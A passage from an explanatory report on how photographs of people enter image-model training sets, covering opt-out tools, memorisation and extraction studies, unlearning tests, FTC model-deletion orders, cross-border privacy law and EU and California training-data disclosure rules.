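Outside the high-risk category, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A model's failure to detect pedestrians in wheelchairs would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether an image generator's tendency to draw too few female CEOs would.

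In January, the EU's data protection authorities asked that the permission be kept narrow and limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity. It also leaves the GDPR in place, so a developer still needs a legal ground such as legitimate interest.

Article 4a permits these tests but doesn't require developers of ordinary image models to run them. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the amendment postponed that duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They can already use Article 4a to prepare.

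The fourth condition makes independent checks difficult, because this permission doesn't let a company pass the labelled pictures to outside researchers. Article 4a also mentions only providers and deployers of AI systems and models, so it may not cover an organisation that only publishes a dataset, even though that organisation's filters affect every model trained on it.

### Is it safer to be left out?

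Some people argue that exclusion protects a group, because a face recognition system that has seen few members of a minority may be less useful for tracking them. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more people in generators' training data can increase the harm generators do. Their main example is fake sexual imagery, which mostly targets women. They expect a filter that favours pictures of women to make this worse, but they have not tested this.

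The usual reply is that a model can still affect people who were left out of its training data. Hong and colleagues argue that a model trained on too few examples of a group can make more mistakes about that group. Police may use a face recognition system on members of a minority even if it works poorly for them, and it may identify the wrong person. A driverless car may fail to notice a wheelchair user, which doesn't protect that person's privacy in any useful sense.

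Most of the filters described here reduce a group's share of the training images without removing the group, which can leave it with more errors and little protection. Creţu and colleagues found that models could still draw children after filtering, although the children usually looked older. A generator can also alter an uploaded photo of a woman without having been trained on pictures of her.

The argument for exclusion is stronger when the tool is itself dangerous, as with a face search engine built to find members of a persecuted minority. Greater accuracy would make such a tool more harmful, but it would be safer not to build it than to rely on gaps in its training data.

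Filtering out a wedding guest's picture gives the guest some privacy and barely affects the model. But if a filter removes pictures of many people like the guest, the model may work less well for that whole group, including people whose pictures were kept.

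## Can a photograph be withdrawn after training?

A wedding guest may persuade the photographer to take a picture off a website, and a curator may agree to delete it from a public dataset, but nobody can recall the copies developers have already downloaded. The only sure way to remove a photograph's influence from a finished model is to retrain the model without that photograph.

### The website

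Once the photographer deletes the file, anyone who tries to download it from that address gets an error. Hong and colleagues found that 21.4 per cent of CommonPool links failed when they tried them, but not all of those pictures had been deleted. Broken links caused 35.4 per cent of the failures, and in 19.0 per cent the server refused access. Some of the refused pictures still opened when the researchers visited the address themselves, so the server had probably blocked the download script.

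Extrapolated to all of CommonPool, the refused downloads come to about 520 million pictures. The pictures' owners now block the download script, but earlier users could download all of them, and the captions and web addresses are still in the table.

The most sensitive items were not much more likely to disappear. Links failed slightly more often than average when the caption mentioned an invoice, a credit card or a Social Security number, and much less often when it mentioned a résumé.

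People can also object to training on a picture without having it taken down. The table lists the main tools and what the guest would have to do to use each one.

| Tool | Who controls it | Effect if developers respect it | What the guest has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Website owner | Crawlers stay out of all or part of a site | Persuade the photographer or the portfolio service |
| Image-level tag | Website owner | Crawlers skip one picture | The same, for every copy on every site |
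| Registry, such as Spawning's | Whoever reports the picture | Curators or developers leave the picture out | Discover that the picture is in a set, then report it |
| Platform objection form | Mainly account holders | The platform doesn't train on that person's posts | Find the form, and hope that it covers other people's posts |

The first two tools are only requests, and a crawler can ignore them. CommonPool's download script followed only the image-level tags, and only if the user left that setting on. A website owner who wanted to keep the script out therefore had to tag every picture. In the sample, about 51,000 downloads failed because of such a tag. The script requested the whole picture before it acted on the tag, so the site still paid for the traffic.

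Registries let people request removal without the website owner's help. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, connected the dataset to a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search for their own information and have it removed. LAION-5B once had a public search page, which its curators recommended for the same purpose. Hong and colleagues point out that strangers could use such a page to gather information about other people. The page is now offline, so people must run the search software themselves to check LAION-5B.

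Objection forms work best for people who post their own pictures, because an objection to Meta, for example, may not cover pictures that someone else posted.

### The public dataset

A curator can delete the guest's row from the table and publish a new version, as LAION did with the links that Human Rights Watch had reported. Developers who download the new version won't get the picture. But publishing it doesn't delete existing copies of the old version, and anyone with both can compare them to see which rows are missing, so removing the picture can draw attention to it.

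### The copies already downloaded

Even withdrawing an entire dataset may not stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of pictures of people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the three original datasets had been withdrawn in 2019 after critics objected to how the curators collected the pictures. These were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC, which came from cameras on Duke University's campus.

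Complete copies of MS-Celeb-1M were still available from two file-sharing archives. Five derived datasets contained its pictures, and 20 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub offered models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found no complete copy of DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still included its images. They closely examined one-fifth of the papers. Within that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The true totals must be higher, since the researchers could not trace every derivative.

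Some of these users may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The licences also did little to limit how the data was used. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, yet 18 GitHub projects released models trained on the dataset under licences that permit commercial use.

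Even researchers concerned about privacy used the withdrawn pictures. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) studied how being in a training set affects a person's chances of being recognised. It used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London provided for a competition in 2019.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since Peng and colleagues counted 21 GitHub projects using it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four still using it in December 2022. But it found them through Google searches, which could easily have missed some, and neither count includes private copies.

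### What a model retains

A model keeps what it learned from a photograph even if the developer deletes every downloaded copy. Most photographs have only a slight influence, spread across the whole model, but the model retains enough of some to reproduce them.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed this with an early version of Stable Diffusion. They chose the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 images from the caption of each. An image generator normally draws something different every time. If at least ten of the 500 were almost identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared them with the training picture. They counted a picture as extracted if its distance from the generated one was no more than 0.15:

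ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here a and b are the two pictures, each a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

The researchers extracted 94 pictures by this measure, or 109 including near-copies they identified by eye. The larger figure is equivalent to one picture for every 3,200 captions, even though the researchers had picked the captions most likely to work. In 58 per cent of the extracted pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person. Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, so a wedding photograph that appears on one or two websites is much less likely to be extracted.

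A photograph that appears only once in the training set can still be reproduced, however. Google's Imagen, which is larger than Stable Diffusion and was trained for longer on a smaller set, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and three of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which had appeared only once. In the same test, Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual pictures.

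The size of the training set affects copying because a model trained for a fixed time uses each picture fewer times when there are more of them. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small generators on different numbers of pictures and drew 500 images from each. With 200 training pictures, 401 of the 500 images were copies. The number of copies fell to 103 with 500 training pictures and to two in one run and six in another with 1,000. There were none with 5,000. When they trained on the same 1,000 pictures for three times as long, the number rose to 24.

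### Linking a name to a face

A model can learn what somebody looks like without being able to reproduce any photograph of them. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues developed a test for this in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022). They showed a CLIP-type model up to 30 photographs of a person and had it choose the best match from 1,000 names, using 21 phrases such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model chose the right name with at least one phrase, they concluded that the training set had included captioned photographs of that person.

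The researchers added photographs of actors, a known number of each, to a training set of 2.8 million pairs. With 75 photographs per person, the test identified more than 95 per cent of the people included. With ten it identified about two thirds, and with one it identified 24.9 per cent for one type of model. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the 100 people who were not in the set.

On models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, the test identified about 70 per cent of the people who appeared fewer than 300 times. It did not wrongly flag anyone who was absent from the data, but the researchers could check this on only eight people, because nearly every actor they looked up was in the training set.

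One captioned photograph might therefore be enough for a model to connect the guest's name with their face, though this is less likely in a training set of billions than in one of 2.8 million. This is a good reason to delete names from captions before training. The test could also help people find out whether a company had used their pictures, but they would have to give the model their name and more photographs.

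### Newer image generators

Recent research has mostly examined open models, which are older than the best commercial image generators. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used four models from the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux families to generate images of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages from their names, then compared the faces with real photographs. The more famous the person, the closer the likeness tended to be. The researchers also tried invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. For the least famous tenth of the real people, their method could not distinguish the models' responses to real and invented names. Even these people are well known enough to have Wikipedia pages, so the models probably can't draw the wedding guest from a name alone.

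It is less clear how often newer models copy whole photographs. *MMDT* (2025) found that later versions of Stable Diffusion raised more concerns about memorisation than earlier ones, and that version 2 had the highest level of memorisation of any model tested. But the models retained the content of a picture more strongly than its exact pixels, so this doesn't show that later versions produced more exact copies. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that some systems still produced largely intact copies of training images even though their training sets had been deduplicated.

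A model's owner can't assume that old memorised pictures are hard to find. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered some from an early Stable Diffusion model without knowing anything about its training set.

*GenAI Confessions* (2025) describes a test for whether a model was trained on a particular photograph, and the test also works on a closed commercial model, Midjourney v6. The user gives the generator the photograph as a starting point and asks for a new version. The new version tends to stay closer to the original if the model was trained on it. Researchers already knew that Stable Diffusion had memorised some of the test pictures, so the test may work less well for an ordinary photograph.

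These results matter legally because European regulators consider that a model may contain personal data if someone can extract that data from it. A removal request could then cover the model as well as the training set.

### Retraining, unlearning and blocking

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing a photograph's influence on a model and suppressing certain content in its output. A developer can do either without achieving the other.

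Retraining the model from scratch without the guest's photograph removes the photograph's influence, because the new model isn't trained on it. But the new model might still generate images of the guest if its training set includes other pictures of them, or generate a similar-looking person by chance.

Retraining a large model for every request would be far too expensive, but a developer could collect requests and handle them together. Developers train new versions of their models anyway, and could leave the guest's photograph out of the next one at very little extra cost. Some methods make retraining less expensive by dividing the training set among several smaller models, so that only the model trained on the photograph needs retraining. These methods give the same guarantee as full retraining, but the developer must plan for them from the start.

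Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. The aim is a procedure U for which

U(A(D), x) ≈ A(D − x)

One common approach is to run training in reverse on the unwanted examples, which makes the model worse at them, while continuing to train on others to preserve the rest of its performance. For some methods, researchers have proved that the adjusted model is probably close to one retrained without those examples. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of these methods were designed for models such as classifiers and are hard to apply to image generators.

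Blocking stops certain outputs without changing the model. *MMDT* found that OpenAI's DALL-E models sometimes refused prompts with celebrities' names, while the open models it tested did not. Blocking suits celebrities better than the guest, because the company would need a photograph or face measurements to recognise the guest in a generated picture. The guest would have to hand over more personal data to get protection. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the filter out.

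A subtler form of blocking steers the generator away from a memorised picture while it generates an image. Majhi and Bagchi tested three such techniques on 36 pictures that they had confirmed Stable Diffusion had memorised. Randomly changing the prompt blocked about two thirds of the copies, changing how the model weighs the prompt's words blocked five sixths, and adjusting the prompt's numerical form blocked all of them. However, the pictures are still in the model, and anyone who switches the technique off can generate them again.

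### How unlearning has fared in tests

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested seven unlearning methods on six models that answer questions about pictures. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a set of personal details, and trained the models on them. They then used each method to make the models forget five of the people, and checked what the models retained.

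The table shows the percentage of questions that one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered correctly. The middle column covers questions that require combining several clues, such as a relative's name and a photograph.

| Model | Facts about the forgotten people | Combining clues about them | Facts about the other 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about anyone | 10.5 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| After learning about all 60 | 98.6 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
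| After gradient ascent (training in reverse) | 86.7 | 64.4 | 99.4 |
| After MMUnlearner, language part only | 44.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| After R2MU | 12.4 | 24.4 | 9.1 |

Gradient ascent barely worked. MMUnlearner more than halved the correct answers to direct questions, but the model could still identify the forgotten people from other clues. The small rise in the middle column is two more correct answers out of 45, so it may be chance. R2MU erased the five people, but it also erased everyone else.

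The test is hard because Sun and colleagues had trained the models intensively on the details, leaving much more to erase than a guest who appears in one picture among billions would. But they also gave every method a complete file on each person to be forgotten, which a developer asked to remove one wedding picture won't have.

Erased material can also come back. Many people fine-tune open image generators, training them a little further on a few pictures of their own. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that common kinds of fine-tuning can weaken or undo the erasure of a concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by George and others in which this happened with every method they examined, even when the new pictures were unrelated to the erased content.

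Li and colleagues think this happens partly because erasure changes parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to restore. Their method makes its changes elsewhere, and they report that it holds up better. However, it erases concepts such as "gun", which is a different task from removing one person's photograph.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control fine-tuning and retest it after each update. Once a model is available for download, the developer can't ensure that an erased face won't reappear.

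### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes avoided these technical problems by making a company delete the whole model. Hintersdorf and colleagues mention two early American cases, Everalbum and Weight Watchers.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those pictures and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. A year later, Weight Watchers agreed to delete data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission, and any algorithms derived from that data.

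The FTC took the same approach in December 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had collected for the system and any models developed from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. In April 2026, Clarifai deleted the models it had trained on OkCupid photographs, also after an FTC investigation, but the FTC had not ordered it to.

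Deleting a model is more reliable than unlearning, but the wedding guest can't count on it. The FTC acts against a company's practices as a whole, not on one person's request. These companies had collected the data from their own users or customers, whereas a web-scale generator learns from billions of pictures, many of which the developer may have used lawfully. European regulators can order a developer to erase a model where that is proportionate, but Bogen and colleagues consider deleting a whole model at one person's request an extreme reading of the GDPR's right to erasure.

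An order also binds only the company it names. If that company has already released the model for download, everyone else's copies continue to work.

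## Can one training set satisfy several countries' laws at once?

A small set of photographs of people who agreed to AI training can come close to satisfying the main privacy laws at once, but a web-scale set of scraped photographs can't do so reliably. Sorting the scraped photographs by country and applying each country's rules to its own group doesn't solve the problem.

### Why sorting by country fails

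Suppose the wedding took place in Italy, the guest lives in Oregon, the photographer's portfolio is on a server in Singapore and the developer is in Seoul. No single location determines which laws apply, because each law has its own test. Oregon's law protects Oregon residents wherever the photo was taken. The GDPR can apply if the developer has a base in the EU or uses the data of people who are there. Illinois courts consider where the events behind a claim took place. Several laws may therefore cover the same picture, so labelling it with one country would be misleading even if the curator knew everything about it.

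Curators usually know very little about where the people in their images live. The CommonPool audit by Hong and colleagues implies that only about three pictures in 1,000 carry exact coordinates, and these show where the camera was, not where the people live. Web addresses are no more helpful, since most of the confirmed résumés came from Bing and Pinterest, whose addresses give no clue to where the people live.

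AI models can often work out where somebody took a picture, but the answer is itself location data. Oregon treats data that locates a person to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres) as sensitive.

Guessing a person's origin from their face is worse, because the guess is data about ethnic origin, which the GDPR restricts even when the guess is wrong. The guess also doesn't show where the person lives. Someone with Korean features in a photograph of São Paulo may well belong to the city's large Korean-Brazilian community.

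### What developers do instead

Some developers apply one strict rule to everyone. Sony's researchers let participants in FHIBE, their set of photographs used with consent, withdraw wherever they lived, so the team didn't need to work out who had a legal right to withdraw. But each published image cost about $74, and some rules can't apply worldwide. For example, China requires companies to store certain street video in China, and a company can't comply by storing all its video in every country.

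A cheaper strict rule is to blur every face, as Meta did in the images it used to train Llama 3's image recognition. That evidently didn't settle all of Meta's legal worries. In September 2024, it released Llama 3.2 under terms that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-reading models. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for such a restriction, without citing a particular problem with the images.

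Withholding a model from Europe reduces the developer's exposure to rules that apply to products offered there. It doesn't remove Europeans' images from the training set, and the GDPR can still apply to the training if the developer has a European base. The restriction also didn't stop Europeans from using products that companies elsewhere had built with the models. A less drastic option is the Irish Data Protection Commission's voluntary review before a product's launch, but its advice concerns data protection in Europe and won't help with a lawsuit in Illinois.

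Platforms can exclude users by region because they usually know where account holders live. In 2024, LinkedIn trained generative AI on data from members in the United States and other countries but not from members in the EU. It did not have to use faces to guess where people lived. However, a European could still appear in a picture that an American member had posted. The exclusion ended in November 2025, when LinkedIn began using European members' data with an opt-out.

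A web scraper has no account records to show which country people live in. It could skip sites with addresses ending in .de or .fr, but it would still collect pictures of German and French people from American sites, and the training set would contain fewer pictures of European streets and homes.

Tesla's experience shows how hard it can be to keep regional training sets apart. Since 2021 it has stored data from its Chinese cars in China. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let the company take training video out of the country, while the US government would not let it train there. Tesla had therefore used publicly available online videos of Chinese streets. Separate storage dealt with the export rule, but it kept Tesla from combining its Chinese footage with footage from elsewhere. Tesla also had no better consent from the pedestrians in the online videos than from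 those in its own footage.

Licensed pictures avoid some of these difficulties. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly mainly on its own stock library, along with openly licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. Adobe has contracts with the library's contributors, so it can trace a picture to its supplier. But a contributor's licence doesn't prove that the people shown agreed to AI training. Adobe said in 2024 that other companies' AI tools had generated about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images, so Firefly may still have learned indirectly from scraped pictures.

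Other developers use licensed pictures only as a supplement. According to a Canadian investigation report posted by British Columbia's privacy commissioner, OpenAI obtained some data from a large stock image vendor, but public internet sources made up "the vast majority" of its training data.

### A street festival in São Paulo

A hypothetical photograph of a street festival in São Paulo shows a child, a woman in a headscarf and, on a stage, a speaker whom the caption names. The photographer posts it under an open licence. A developer scrapes it in California and sells a model trained on it in the EU, Illinois and South Korea.

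Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, is the law most likely to protect these people, though the developer might start with the laws of its three markets. The LGPD covers data collected in Brazil, which includes data about people who are there at the time of collection, so it probably applies even though the developer sells nothing there.

The other laws offer the three people less:

- California's privacy law protects California residents, so scraping the picture there doesn't bring Brazilians under it.
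- The GDPR applies if the training is part of the activities of an office the developer has in the EU. Without such an office, selling the model to Europeans may not be enough, because the people in the picture are in Brazil.
- An Illinois court would probably find that measuring Brazilian faces in California happened outside Illinois.
- South Korea's law is also unlikely to cover people in Brazil unless the developer handles their data through a Korean business.

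The open licence doesn't change any of this, because it comes from the photographer. The developer can keep the picture as it is, blur the faces or drop it.

| | Keep | Blur the faces | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Recognisable | Recognisable mainly to people who know the clothes or companions | Not in the set |
| Woman | Face and possible religion visible | Headscarf still visible, but harder to connect with her | Not in the set |
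| Speaker | Name linked to face and event | Name still linked to the event | Not in the set |
| What the model can learn | The whole scene | The scene, but not faces or expressions | Nothing from this picture |

Keeping the picture is the hardest choice to defend. The headscarf may reveal the woman's religion, and Brazilian law doesn't allow legitimate interest as a ground for using sensitive data. Under the GDPR, the developer couldn't claim that she had made this information public, since the photographer posted the picture. The child's interests also carry heavy weight under both laws. The speaker chose to address a crowd and so has a weaker objection to being shown, but the caption could still reveal their political or religious views.

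Blurring faces works only as part of a larger clean-up. The developer should also take the name out of the caption, delete the camera metadata and remove the link to the original. Even then the picture might not be anonymous, but the developer could argue much more convincingly that it used no more personal data than it needed, at least for a model that recognises street scenes. For a portrait generator, licensed portraits would be a better source.

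Dropping the picture is the safest choice for these three people, and losing one picture barely affects the model. But dropping pictures works badly as a general rule. To drop every picture with a headscarf, the developer would need software that looks for signs of religion, and the training set would lose many Muslim women, along with the festivals and streets around them.

Blurring every face by default avoids that kind of sorting. The developer can then drop pictures whose main subject is the sensitive detail, such as a close-up of a child in a hospital bed. This seems the best general rule for recognition models, although the software it depends on misses some faces.

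### Duties that pull against each other

A developer has to scan faces to blur them. Ordinary detection, which draws a rectangle around each face, is fairly safe legally, but some detectors also report the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Those positions look more like the "face geometry" in Illinois's law, so a cautious developer would keep only the rectangles and delete them after blurring.

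The conflict is sharper when one person asks for removal. If the woman from São Paulo doesn't know which pictures of her are in the set, the developer may be able to find them only by running face recognition on everyone in it. The developer could instead ask her for a web address or a copy of the picture, then keep a hash of that file to stop the same picture, though not other photographs of her, from returning with the next scrape. The hash is a small permanent record of something she wanted deleted, but it isn't a measurement of her face.

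Removing one person's data can also affect other people. Hong and colleagues cite research in which a model memorised some of the personal information left after a clean-up.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. In a copyright case, Meta said it had used only nine issues of magazines published over 17 years, which the judge found "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Plaintiffs can't easily test such a statement without records of the training data. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order lasted about four months.

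The same conflict is most serious for abuse images. Possessing them is a crime, but an online service that reports one to the US clearing house for such reports must keep the report's contents for a year.

European law partly resolves this conflict by letting a company refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but this exception doesn't entitle the company to keep training on the data. A sensible arrangement is to remove the image from the training set and keep a record of its web address, hash and dates of use, with restricted access and a set date for deleting the record.

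Developers also need records to prove that they complied. Sony's consent system depends on a list of names, because Sony has to know which pictures belong to a participant in order to honour a withdrawal. For scraped pictures, the GDPR doesn't require a developer to identify people just to answer their requests. Hong and colleagues doubt, though, that regulators would readily accept a company's claim that it has somebody's data but can't find it. They also point out that a company holding scraped driving licences might have to warn the owners after a hack, with no way to contact most of them.

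Many checks don't require a list of people. A developer can record which detector it used, at what threshold, and how many faces the detector missed in a sample that people inspected. A regulator could use these records to judge how careful the developer was, but they wouldn't help anyone find out whether a particular picture was in the training set.

### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of their training data. Companies have until August 2027 for models released before that date. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

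- The approximate number of images, as one of three ranges: under a million, a million to a billion, or more than a billion.
- The name of each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind that the company used.
- For data the company scraped itself, the crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
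- Whether the company used licensed data or data from its own users, and of what kind.
- The measures it took to remove illegal content.

The Commission hopes the summaries will help people exercise their data protection rights, but the summaries don't have to list individual pictures. If the developer had trained on CommonPool, the summary would probably name that dataset, and the woman from São Paulo could try to search the public table. If the developer had done its own scraping, she might find only the name of a photo-sharing site. If it had licensed her picture, she might learn only that it used some licensed images. The template therefore requires the least detail about licensed images, which companies present as the safest data.

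Early in 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published the required summaries of their training data, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). More summaries appeared around 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

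Researchers at Trinity College Dublin track the summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By December 2026 they had found 80 summaries and graded 64. They also listed another 46 models, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, that they believed needed a summary but didn't appear to have one. The grades run from A+ to F and follow a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The table shows the grades for some image models.

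| Model | Company | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Bria and Adobe, which have the best grades for usefulness, promote their models as trained on licensed data, so they may have less to lose by describing it. The grades measure how well a company describes its data, not whether it used the data lawfully.

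The most serious omission is the names of the websites that companies crawled. The template asks for them, but none of the summaries found by August included them, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most companies that used Common Crawl didn't say which snapshots they used, so outsiders couldn't check which pages were included. The summary for xAI's Grok didn't mention removing child abuse images. The Commission's AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

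### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI released to Californians since 2022, so the São Paulo developer would be exempt if it sold its model only in the EU, Illinois and South Korea. The text on the legal site FindLaw lists twelve topics that developers must cover, including whether the datasets contain personal information and whether the developer cleaned or altered them, and why. The EU template doesn't address either point as directly.

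Companies' disclosures so far are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in under 300 words. It says that OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information but that some of its data "may include" it. It describes data cleaning only as "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI blurred any faces. Anthropic also acknowledges that its data may include personal information, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

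California's training data law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it under its unfair competition law (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). In December 2025 xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the law requires only general facts about a product, which help people compare AI systems, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

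In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continues. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reported, so developers must still publish the information the law requires.

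xAI's trade secret argument is weak if California accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, which reveal almost nothing to competitors or to the people in the pictures. If the state required more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's objection would be stronger. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling in the appeal would undermine AI transparency laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.
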